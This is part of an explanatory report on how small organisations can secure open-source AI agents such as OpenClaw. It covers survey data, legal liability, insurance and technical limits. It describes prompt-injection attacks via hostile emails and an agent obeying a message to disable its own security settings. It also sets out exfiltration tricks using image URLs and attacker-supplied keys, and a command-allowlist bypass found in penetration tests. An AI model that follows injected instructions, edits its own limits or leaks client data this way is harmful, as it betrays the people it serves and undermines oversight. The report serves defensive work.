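Small organisations report fewer security breaches than large ones, but they have fewer people and barriers to stop one mistake from affecting the whole business. When an agent makes that mistake, the organisation that runs it usually bears most of the loss under the harness's licence and the model provider's terms, and insurance may not cover it.

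### Who looks after security

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities surveyed between August and December 2025. The researchers asked each organisation for the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses (fewer than ten staff), this was usually the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% put forward someone in an IT job. In small businesses (10 to 49 staff), it was most often an office manager. In 35% of charities, it was a trustee.

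These job titles show who answered the survey, so they do not give the exact share of organisations with a specialist. But DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that organisations with fewer than 50 employees typically employ no security or IT professional.

| Measure | Micro businesses | Small businesses | Large businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 42% | 25% |
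| Staff training on security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 84% | 17% |
| Continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 85% | 20% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 48% | 9% |
| Specific cyber insurance policy | 8% | 15% | 32% | 5% |

The gap is just as wide for incident response plans, which 76% of large businesses have, against 21% of micro businesses and 19% of charities. Backups are much more common: 88% of all businesses and 72% of charities keep them, but DSIT gives no figure for how many have tried to restore one. An organisation that has never tested a restore may discover a fault in its backups only after its agent has deleted something.

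Results from other countries are similar but less reliable. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, 46% of which had no security measures or only minimal ones. The sample is not representative because the OECD reached the firms through online platforms they already used. They were probably more comfortable with technology than average, which makes the 46% more worrying.

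### How many small organisations use agents

No national survey yet counts the small organisations that run open-source agents, but surveys of AI in general show wide use. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten staff used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more.

Agents account for a small part of this use, though estimates vary greatly. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of British businesses with at least five employees used AI in early 2025, and 7% of those used agents. That is about one business in 90, but the interviews ended six months before OpenClaw existed. MyBusinessFuture's *AI Agents in SMEs* cites a Salesforce finding that 16.6% of small and medium-sized German firms used agents in 2026, up from 8.5% a year earlier. That figure may be too high, because Salesforce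 sells agents and some firms may call a simple chatbot an agent. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes an American survey in which only 6% of the small-business workers who used AI had it automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

Owners may also not know which AI tools their staff use. ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap overstates hidden use at work. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found a similar gap in the United States, where workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. If a bookkeeper installs OpenClaw on an office laptop to tidy her inbox, nobody else in the practice can supervise the agent.

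Even organisations that adopt AI openly often make no security arrangements for it. Among British businesses that were using or considering AI, 24% had practices to manage its security risks, and 31% had no plans for any. Terminology can also mislead organisations. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that it used "closed-source AI" so that its data stayed internal. Data sent to a closed model normally goes to the provider, although the charity may have had a good contract covering it.

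### How one login can open the whole business

A large company usually divides access among many people, so an agent that works for one of them can reach only part of the company's systems. A small office often uses the same few logins for everything, so an agent with one of those logins may be able to reach most of its systems.

Suppose all ten people in the accountancy practice share one login for the records system, and a partner gives it to the agent. The agent can then do whatever any of them can do. The system's history lists every change under the shared name, so nobody can tell whether the agent or a colleague made it. Cancelling the login to stop the agent would also lock out all the staff, perhaps on the day before a filing deadline, so a partner might hesitate for an hour while the agent continued.

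An agent is more dangerous when it runs under the owner's account, because it can then create users, change passwords and delete backups. In small firms, the owner often sets up the agent. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights to specific users, but this does not help if one of those users installs the agent. If the same login also opens the cloud backups, one bad run could delete both the files and their copies.

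An outside IT provider can reduce these dangers or add to them. Some organisations told DSIT that their provider watched for trouble outside office hours, which a ten-person practice could not do itself. But a provider often holds administrator access to many clients' systems. If it runs an agent with that access, one misunderstanding or hostile message could affect all those clients, including firms that never chose to use an agent. There may also be nobody monitoring an agent that the practice runs, because the practice assumes the provider is doing so and the provider does not know the agent exists.

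Few small firms check for this. The chief executive of one small business said that "ultimately [the IT provider] has the final say in control". The practice could ask its provider which agents have access to its systems, whether they use separate accounts and how to cut them off outside working hours. It could send these questions in one email, though a small customer can't always insist on good answers.

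Small size has advantages too. The practice may have only five or six important systems, and one partner can list them in an afternoon. She can give the agent its own account, remove its access to the bank and tell everyone over lunch. Before removing a permission, a large company might need weeks to find every program that depends on it. An agent also has fewer places to do unexpected things when there are fewer systems.

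The survey evidence fits this more favourable view. In DSIT's survey, 42% of micro businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large ones. The median cost that businesses reported for their most disruptive incident was £0, and only the top 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. These figures are a reason not to buy expensive protection for every agent. But they mostly concern phishing (deceptive messages sent to people), and they cover only incidents that organisations noticed. DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying breaches. An agent with an owner's access could also do much more damage than a typical phishing email, and past costs can't show how often that will happen.

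### When someone else's agent finds the way in

An organisation that runs no agents can still suffer a loss from someone else's. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. A small office can be exposed in the same way when a web designer publishes code containing a password, or when an old booking page still accepts a former employee's login.

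Criminals have long searched for such openings, and most want money or data they can sell. An agent may instead use any login that helps it finish a task, even if the owner has nothing worth stealing. An obscure charity can therefore no longer assume that intruders will ignore it. The exposed login may also open a service that the charity shares with others, giving the intruder a way into somebody else's system.

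Ordinary precautions help, but many organisations lack them. In DSIT's survey, 47% of businesses and 38% of charities required a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone. Even this would not stop someone using a stolen token, because tokens usually let software in without the second step. The cheapest remedy is to cancel old tokens and accounts and replace any that have appeared in public. That may take half a day, and it may break a forgotten program that still needs one of them.

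A bystander may also never learn what happened. Only 33% of businesses monitor user activity, and an agent with a valid login looks much like the login's owner. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them.

The bystander's legal position is uncertain. It has no contract with the agent's operator, so no contract limits what it can claim, but it would normally have to prove that the operator owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty and caused the loss. The agent's logs, which it would need as evidence, belong to the operator. A court may also reduce the compensation if the bystander was careless with its own password. Computer misuse laws were written for people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and they fit poorly where the operator did not know what its agent was doing.

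Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. No court appears to have decided yet what a developer or deployer owes a stranger whose systems its agent entered.

### What licences and contracts leave with the deployer

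The MIT licence that lets the practice use OpenClaw for free also provides the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the developers' liability for claims or damages. If a flaw in OpenClaw exposes the client inbox, the practice will therefore probably have no claim against the volunteers who wrote the code. This protection is reasonable, since few people would give software away if any user's loss could bankrupt them.

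A disclaimer is unlikely to protect someone who deliberately hides password-stealing code in a skill, but the victim has to find that person before suing. Skill authors on a public directory may use invented names and live in another country, so the right to sue them is of little practical use.

If the practice pays for a model, it knows which company supplies it, but the contract limits how much the practice can recover. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have generally capped liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. If the practice pays £50 a month, the cap is £600, however much a faulty run costs. Such terms also tend to make customers responsible for checking the model's output and for how they use the service. A ten-person firm has almost no power to negotiate these terms. Some countries let courts set aside unreasonable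 limits in standard contracts, but no court appears to have ruled on these caps in a dispute about an agent's actions.

Buying a finished product may give a small organisation better safeguards, but not much more compensation if something goes wrong. Its contract with a local IT provider is often easier to change than the one with the product's vendor. For a modest extra fee, the provider may agree to set up the agent's accounts and accept responsibility for its own setup mistakes.

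### What the organisation owes its customers

The practice can't pass these disclaimers on to its clients so easily. Under British consumer law, a business has to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty in its terms. If the agent sends a client the wrong payment date and she incurs a penalty, she can claim against the practice without knowing which model it used.

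The best-known decision on this point is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, and he relied on it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

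The case is a useful but limited guide, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information. An agent that cancels a customer's order or changes her records raises harder questions, such as whether the business is bound by an agreement it told the agent not to make. Courts will probably start from the position that an organisation is responsible for the tools it uses, but few have ruled on agents that do more than give information.

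### Data protection law and the cost of a safeguard

Data protection law requires safeguards to be proportionate. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires measures that suit the risk. When choosing them, an organisation must consider the likelihood and severity of harm to people, the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of its data use. The UK has kept the same test in its version of the GDPR.

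The risk is considerable for the accountancy practice because tax records reveal people's incomes and debts. The practice would struggle to justify going without a read-only login, which costs little. It could more easily justify not hiring a programmer to rebuild the agent around CaMeL. Even so, if no affordable measure makes a use safe enough, the practice has to narrow the use or give it up.

The state of the art changes as knowledge spreads. Prompt injection is now well known, so a deployer can hardly claim that a hostile email was unforeseeable. Official advice may also influence what a regulator expects. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that security agencies from five countries recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That guidance focuses on critical infrastructure and defence, so a small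 office may have good reasons to depart from it. It should write those reasons down.

Written reasons matter because, after a breach, an organisation has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency. The court also held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, and that an organisation does not escape a compensation claim merely because an outsider carried out the attack. A page listing the agent's permissions and the reasons for them would help the practice prove that its measures were appropriate. Writing the page takes an hour or two, and it needs updating whenever the permissions change.

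These duties apply even when no attacker is involved. If the agent mistakenly sends one client's tax figures to another, that is a personal data breach. The practice normally has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A bystander whose exposed password leads to the loss of customer data has the same duty.

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some of its rules also vary with an organisation's size. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which covers tax preparers among others, requires a security programme that suits a firm's size and complexity and the sensitivity of its customers' information. A firm that holds information on fewer than 5,000 consumers does not need a written incident response plan, but it still has to control who can open customer records and require more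 than a password for access.

### The EU's AI Act and product liability rules

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend more on what an agent does than on who runs it. The main duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

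An agent that drafts replies about tax deadlines is unlikely to be high-risk, but it probably would be if the practice told it to rank job applicants. The practice might then count as the system's provider as well as its deployer, because it would have given general-purpose software a high-risk purpose. Providers have much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. No court has decided how this rule applies to someone who only types a new instruction into an open-source agent. A small organisation can easily avoid the question by keeping its agent away from hiring and credit decisions.

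The new EU Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers a foundation that gives OpenClaw away. The exemption does not cover a company that sells a product containing the same code, so Microsoft could be liable for a defect in Scout that originated in OpenClaw's code.

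The directive will do little for the practice's own losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use for work, so the practice could not claim for a business loss such as a deleted client database. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, so the practice would have to rely on its contracts and on national law. Courts have yet to decide what makes an AI agent defective, or how much funding or paid support turns an open-source project into a commercial activity.

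### What insurance may leave out

Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss, if the policy includes it. In DSIT's survey, 47% of businesses and 35% of charities had some cover for cyber risks, mostly as part of a wider policy. A further 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cover, even though the person responsible for security answered the question.

An insurance policy's wording may also be poorly suited to losses caused by an agent. Cyber insurance often covers unauthorised access to a system, but an agent that deletes a mailbox using a login its owner gave it arguably had authorised access, so the insurer might refuse to pay. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over poor work, may suit a wrong tax figure better, but it will not necessarily pay to restore the practice's own files.

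Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In the United States, the insurance data company Verisk prepared standard wording that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader wording that excludes almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability cover. Other companies sell policies specifically for AI errors. The available wordings do not show how many small organisations have an exclusion in their policies, and courts have had little chance to interpret these exclusions.

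Insurance can still be worth buying, partly for the help that comes with it. One medium-sized firm told DSIT it had taken out a policy mainly because only one employee handled security and needed professional advice. The price may depend on the precautions an organisation already takes. A charity said insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security controls.

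Before the accountancy practice connects its agent to client records, it should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm to the practice and to other people caused by an agent using valid credentials. When it renews the policy, it should describe the agent accurately, even though this may raise the premium, because the insurer may refuse a claim if the application was wrong.

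## Which technical limits can a small organisation place around an agent?

In about a day, a small organisation can give an agent its own machine, separate logins and read-only access to important records. These limits prevent much of the serious damage that a hijacked or mistaken agent could do. Containers and network restrictions add protection but take more skill to set up. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so the owner has to turn it on.

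### Instructions to the model and limits outside it

OpenClaw and similar agents keep their standing instructions in a few text files. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that security guidance in these files takes effect only if the model follows it, so text that arrives later can override it. For example, if the practice tells the model to "open only the file of the client who wrote to us", a persuasive email can still lead it to open other clients' files.

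Separate software can enforce a limit outside the model by deciding whether each action goes ahead. An email that causes the model to attempt a forbidden action doesn't affect that decision, because the software never reads the email. If the agent's login opens only the files of current clients, a request for a former client's file fails, whatever reason the request includes. The practice can also test such a limit and expect the same result the next day.

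The agent must not be able to change its own limits. When Pirch and colleagues sent OpenClaw a chat message telling it to edit its settings and disable its security measures, it did so. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex's standard sandbox settings prevent this by making its configuration folder read-only. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, relies on the operating system to enforce file and network limits on each command and any program the command starts, according to *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

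These limits are crude, though. A records system can refuse a login but can't check whether a draft quotes the right tax year, so the practice still needs instructions for anything it can't express as a permission.

### The work each limit takes

The table lists eight limits, ordered roughly by how much protection each gives for the effort it takes. The hours are estimates for a ten-person office with one agent. An outside IT provider could do most of the harder work.

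| Limit | Skill needed | Time to set up | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account and machine | Ordinary office IT | 2–4 hours, plus a small computer or rented server | Very little |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Ordinary office IT | 2–3 hours | An hour every three months |
| Read-only access | Administrator of the system concerned | Up to an hour per system | A quick test after changes |
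| Container or virtual machine | Confidence with typed commands | 4–8 hours | About an hour a month |
| Allowlist for outgoing connections | Some knowledge of networks | 4–8 hours | Corrections in the first weeks |
| Vetted skills at fixed versions | Ability to read simple code | 1–2 hours per skill | The same again for each new version |
| Prompt updates | Ordinary office IT | An hour | Half an hour a week |
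| Spending cap | None | 15 minutes | None |

### Separate machines, logins and read-only access

An operating system normally stops one user's programs from opening another user's private files. An agent with its own account therefore can't read the passwords saved in a partner's browser, and an agent on its own machine has no such passwords near it. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, advises keeping these agents off company computers. It recommends a separate machine, a rented virtual machine or, at the very least, a separate user account, and tells owners to assume that somebody will eventually break in.

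A separate machine doesn't limit what the agent does through services it has logged in to. Owners weaken the separation when they give the agent's account administrator rights, connect the office's shared drive or sign in to their own browser profile. The practice can put the machine on the router's guest network, which usually keeps it away from other office computers. The agent can then still reach the records system if it is online, but not if the records are on a server in the office.

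The agent then needs its own credentials. A narrow credential gives access to only one service or part of one. A short-lived credential expires after a set time, perhaps an hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. Auth0, which sells login software, recommends limited credentials for agents and advises owners to assume that anything an agent can see might leak. The company benefits from concern about login security, but organisations can follow this advice without buying its products.

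Either kind of credential can be misused while it is valid. Many services used by small firms offer only permanent keys, which the practice has to replace itself every few months. A common mistake is to create short-lived tokens but leave the permanent key that produces them on the agent's machine. Another is to give the agent a colleague's login to avoid paying for an eleventh user on the records system, even though one may cost only a few pounds a month.

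Permissions can also be broader than they look. With Gmail, for example, the permission that lets a program write drafts also lets it send them. The practice could instead give the agent its own mailbox, forward copies of client emails there, and have the mail service block that mailbox from sending to outside addresses. Staff would copy approved drafts into replies from the shared address. This would add perhaps half a minute to each reply, but the agent couldn't delete a client's original email.

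Read-only access blocks any change to the records system from the agent's login. This prevents the agent from deleting files or altering bank details, whether because of an attack or a misunderstanding. It doesn't prevent copying, and some "viewer" accounts can export the entire client list at once. Owners can also set the restriction in the wrong place, for instance by hiding the on-screen edit button while the same login can still make changes through the programming interface. They can test the restriction by trying to change a made-up client's record through the interface the agent uses.

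### Containers and outgoing connections

A container gives a program its own restricted view of files and the network while sharing the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it is usually harder to break out of but needs more memory. Either can stop an agent's commands from reaching files the owner has not shared. Thoughtworks warns that no sandbox removes the basic trade-off, because the owner still has to choose what the agent can reach and therefore what could be lost.

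According to OpenAI, for example, commands run in the Codex sandbox with the standard settings can write only in the working folder and can't use the network, but they can read much of the rest of the machine, because programming tools need files from many places. They may also be able to read any keys stored in those files. An agent could also plant malicious code in a package that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. In the accountancy practice, the equivalent would be an agent saving a spreadsheet with a harmful macro in a permitted folder, which a colleague then opens on her own computer.

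Owners can undo most of a container's protection by sharing their entire home folder with it or by letting it control the software that creates containers. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, got inside the containers of two commercial agent products. One had access to a store of copies of customers' code, and the other did not restrict outgoing connections. Protections built for coding tools have also failed, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* and PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

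With an allowlist for outgoing connections, a firewall or similar program blocks every internet address the owner has not approved. This can stop a hijacked agent from uploading client records to a stranger's server or downloading more hostile code. Thoughtworks calls this the most underrated control for agents. The practice's list might contain the model provider, the mail service, the records system and the tax authority's website. Its agent could then no longer search the web, which would be a much bigger problem for an office that used its agent for research.

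The allowlist can't stop data from leaving through an approved service. An attacker with an account at the same model provider could send the agent an email containing a key to that account and instructions to upload files there. A simple allowlist would let the upload through because it goes to a permitted address. Owners make this easier when they approve a large cloud company's entire domain because one tool needs it. They may also apply the list only to the agent's browser, but typed commands and skills make their own connections, so the restriction should cover the whole machine or container.

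### Skills, updates and spending

Vetting a skill means reading its text and code before installing it. The practice should reject any skill that requires a separate program from an unfamiliar site. After installing a skill, the practice should keep that version and turn off automatic updates, so that the author can't later replace harmless code with something malicious. Vetting is worth an hour or two, because *ASTELD* reports that 1,184 malicious skills were eventually identified on ClawHub.

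Even a careful reviewer can't predict everything an agent will do with a skill. Pirch and colleagues explain that the model chooses which tools to call while it works, so the same text can lead to different actions with another model or task. Reviewers also miss things, and those who read only the description on ClawHub haven't vetted the code at all. The practice could avoid most of this reviewing by installing one skill instead of ten.

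Unlike skills, the harness needs regular updates, because old versions contain flaws that attackers can look up. @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ*, a Japanese article on version 2.0, reports that OpenClaw had previously published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. For a small office, a fixed half-hour of updates every week, with urgent security fixes in between, is more realistic than installing every release the day it comes out.

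Updating fixes known flaws, but it doesn't correct weak settings or a weak design, and it can cause new problems. OpenClaw 2.0 moves saved conversations into a database, and conversations created afterwards don't appear if the owner goes back to an old version. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) therefore recommends a verified backup before the upgrade. Owners often update OpenClaw but forget the operating system or the container it runs in. A vetted skill kept at one version may also turn out to have a flaw, so it still needs an occasional check.

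With a spending cap, the model provider stops serving the agent once its bill reaches a set amount. This limits the cost of a task that repeats all night or of a thief using a stolen key, but it doesn't protect data. The usual mistake is to set an email alert, which can go unread overnight, instead of a hard stop. Prepaid credit works well if the owner turns off automatic top-ups. The agent needs its own cap, because a runaway task could use up a shared one and cut off other software on the same account.

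### How OpenClaw's own defences performed

Pirch and colleagues ran the most direct test of OpenClaw's protections. They installed OpenClaw and three other open-source agents on virtual machines and tried 16 attacks, most of them against the recommended default settings. The other agents were IronClaw, a rewrite of the OpenClaw idea with security as its main aim; Nanobot, a deliberately small agent; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default although the documentation recommends it.

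| What the attacks tried to do | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run unapproved commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach another user's or skill's data, or alter memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's program files, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact outsiders or fetch any web page | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Erase or evade security records | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
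| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw. Four didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, so part of their better result comes from having fewer features. The third row is the best evidence for sandboxing. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five tests, while the three agents with some form of sandbox failed two of 15 between them. The agents also differ in other ways, so the sandbox may not explain the whole gap.

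None of the four prevented a user from obtaining another user's secret or making the agent send messages to a stranger. The practice should therefore not let clients and partners talk to the same agent. Two installations with separate logins would take longer to maintain, but neither could reveal information held only by the other.

OpenClaw's built-in security check was also weak. Among other things, it looks for "eval", a command that runs text as code, but it missed the command when the bracket that follows it was on the next line. A clean result is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe.

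The test measures what an attacker can achieve once the model cooperates, not how often a model will cooperate. Most of the attacks came from somebody who could already message the agent, and the researchers allowed three attempts at each. In the main test, which used an open-weight Qwen model, 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and seven against IronClaw. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, OpenClaw's total fell to five and IronClaw's to six. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, but the drop for OpenClaw is large. They did not adapt their messages to GPT-5.5, so a patient attacker would probably have done better.

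### The defaults of OpenClaw 2.0

Pirch and colleagues tested an April 2026 version of OpenClaw, and version 2.0 has since added several controls. According to @IT, an owner can restrict an agent's file access to its working folder, choose a permission mode for each session and limit which internet hosts receive a particular secret. OpenClaw also shows a plugin's source and version before installation. Help Net Security reports that setup now stops if it would put an installation on a network without a login, which addresses one cause of the exposed control panels found in February.

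OpenClaw's sandbox remains off by default. Without it, tools run directly on the host machine, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. Turning it on isolates the tools but leaves the gateway, the part with the most reported flaws, outside. OpenClaw's documentation for a June version also described the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". An owner who wants to contain the gateway too has to run the whole installation in a virtual machine or on a separate computer.

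OpenClaw 2.0 also doesn't encrypt the secrets it stores. Its interface doesn't display a secret again after it is saved, but a program that can read the underlying file may be able to copy it. With the sandbox off, that could include a command the agent runs. Encrypting the computer's disk protects the file if someone steals the machine while it is switched off, but not while the agent is running. Credentials with narrow permissions are a better safeguard because they limit what a copied secret can be used for.

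Two other features can mislead a small office. During its initial setup, OpenClaw looks for AI accounts already on the machine, such as an existing ChatGPT or Claude login. This saves time, but on a partner's laptop it could connect the agent to her personal account. Version 2.0 also lets colleagues share sessions, but Help Net Security notes that its sharing controls are not a security boundary. They can help people who trust each other organise work, but are unsuitable for keeping one client's affairs separate from another's.

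Later releases may have changed these defaults. The headline summary of OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1*, lists full backups and a way to discover installed skills, but no change to the sandbox or to stored secrets. Such summaries often leave out smaller changes, so owners should check both settings after each major update.

### When permission rules overlap

OpenClaw's sandbox can be off, on for every session, or on for every session except the owner's main one. The last option leaves the session with the most authority outside the sandbox. A separate "elevated" setting lets chosen commands run on the host even when the sandbox is on. If the practice allows one elevated command to get a skill working and turns on the sandbox a month later, that command can still run on the host. Both settings work as described, but the partner who turned on the sandbox may not know about the exception.

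Eykholt and colleagues found a comparable fault in one of the commercial products they tested. It had lists of permitted and forbidden commands, but it skipped the forbidden list once a command matched the permitted one. An attacker could therefore run a forbidden command by attaching it to a permitted one. Some permitted commands could also start other programs through little-known options. The product wasn't OpenClaw, so the finding shows how such rules can go wrong but not how often OpenClaw's owners make this mistake. Version 2.0's session modes and team roles do give owners more settings to combine.

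The practice can check its limits for gaps by having someone log in to the agent's account and try to open a file outside the permitted folder, visit an unlisted website and send an email to an outside address. Asking the agent to do these things is a weaker test, because the model may refuse out of caution even when the technical limit is missing. The agent's tools may also run under different settings from the account, so the best check is to trigger each tool from a test skill. This may take an IT provider an hour or two.

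### NanoClaw and the operating-system approach

NanoClaw, an open-source agent, runs each agent in its own container by default. Owners don't have to remember to turn isolation on, and a fault in one agent is less likely to affect another. OpenClaw 2.0 can use the same container software, Docker, but doesn't by default, according to Root.cz's *OpenClaw 2.0 míří do firem*, a short Czech news item. NanoClaw also has less code than OpenClaw for an attacker to exploit.

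A container doesn't protect a mailbox that the agent inside it can access. If the practice gave NanoClaw its old shared login, a hijacked agent could still change every client's record. NanoClaw also has fewer features than OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues didn't test it, so there is no comparable measure of how well its isolation works. Its default isolation is still a good reason to choose it for an office that needs only a few functions and has nobody to set up a sandbox. *ASTELD* compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran mainly on the owner's machine and offered the security a large company would expect.

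Pirch and colleagues argue that harnesses should treat models as operating systems treat users. The kernel, the core of an operating system, doesn't depend on users behaving well. Programs must request access to files and the network through the kernel, which applies the same rules even if somebody has tricked the user. In an agent, the harness would take the kernel's place and the model would be the untrusted user. Skills would correspond to programs, and tools to the requests programs make to the kernel.

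Under this design, a skill would have to declare what access it needs, as a phone app does, so a weather skill could not request access to email. Each tool would receive only the data for its own step, whereas all four tested agents put everything into one shared conversation. The harness would keep its records where neither the model nor a skill could erase them. Most of these ideas have been used in ordinary computing for decades, and the researchers think that combining protections already found in different existing agents would bring real improvement.

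The comparison between skills and apps has limits, because language models still can't reliably tell instructions from data. People also tend to approve whatever permissions an app requests, and they would probably do the same for skills. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) attributes the danger to a combination of untrusted content, independent action, add-ons and broad access. Better enforcement can narrow that access, but an agent that answers clients' emails will always have to read untrusted content.

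A ten-person practice can apply the same principle with tools it already has, even though it can't redesign its harness. Its mail service, records system and firewall can block the agent's requests, whatever the harness does.

### The practice's agent before and after

Suppose a partner set up the practice's agent in one afternoon and instructed it only to save drafts. The agent followed this instruction, but its credentials allowed it to do much more. The practice later decides to put all eight limits in place.

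| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Partner's administrator account, with the shared drive connected | Ordinary account on a computer used for nothing else |
| Email | Full access to the shared inbox, including sending and deleting | Own mailbox with copies of client emails; no sending outside the practice |
| Client records | The staff's shared login, which can change everything | Own read-only login, for current clients only |
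| Files | Every file on the computer and shared drive | One folder inside a virtual machine |
| Internet | Any address | Model provider, mail service, records system and tax authority |
| Skills | Nine from ClawHub, with automatic updates | One, which a partner and the IT provider have read, at a fixed version |
| Credentials | Permanent keys in an ordinary file | One per service, replaced every three months if they don't expire sooner |
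| Updates | Whenever somebody remembers | Weekly, after a backup |
| Model spending | No limit | £75 a month, then a hard stop |

By the earlier estimates, the changes would take two to four working days, including about a day for the machine, the credentials and the read-only login. The practice would lose the agent's web searches and eight skills, and staff would have to copy each approved draft into a reply.

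### What a hijacked agent could still do

Suppose the email with the fake note from a partner now arrives, and the model follows it. Before these limits were in place, the agent could have emailed every client's records to the attacker, deleted the originals and searched the shared drive for passwords. It can still look up any current client, because its job requires those records, but it can't alter them, and the mail service and firewall block its direct attempts to send them to the attacker.

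The attacker could instead get the agent to put another client's figures near the end of a long draft, where a busy member of staff might not notice them. The agent could also add an image to the draft and hide the figures in the image's web address. If a colleague's mail program loads images automatically, opening the draft would send the figures out from her computer, where the agent's allowlist doesn't apply. The practice can prevent this by allowing only plain-text drafts, but they can't include logos or formatting.

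An attacker can still get the agent to send data out through an approved service by supplying a key to an account there. OpenClaw 2.0's limits on where secrets can go protect the practice's own keys, but they wouldn't stop the agent from using a key that arrived in an email. Removing the agent's general command and upload tools, which it doesn't need for drafting replies, would make this much harder.

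The hijacked agent could also do harm without sending anything. It could save a false note that a client's payment date had changed, and later drafts might repeat it. It could leave an urgent message out of its summary, although staff could still find the original unread in the shared inbox. Or it could use up the £75 during filing season, and staff would have to answer every email themselves until somebody raised the cap.

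The largest remaining risk is that one login can read every current client's records. The practice could pay a programmer to put a small lookup program between the agent and the records system. The program would take the sender's address from the mail service, find the matching client and return only that client's figures. It might take a day or two to build, and it would need a rule for clients who write from a new address. An attacker who took over one client's mailbox could then obtain only that client's records.

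## What can human approval, monitoring and recovery add?

Even with all the technical limits, the accountancy practice relies on staff to notice another client's figures in a draft. People are fairly good at this when they review a few important actions and can see what each one will do, but poor at it when they have to approve dozens of routine requests. Records and alerts can reveal some of what reviewers miss, and separate backups let the practice repair part of the damage.

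### How often people stop a bad action

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts that ask permission for a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

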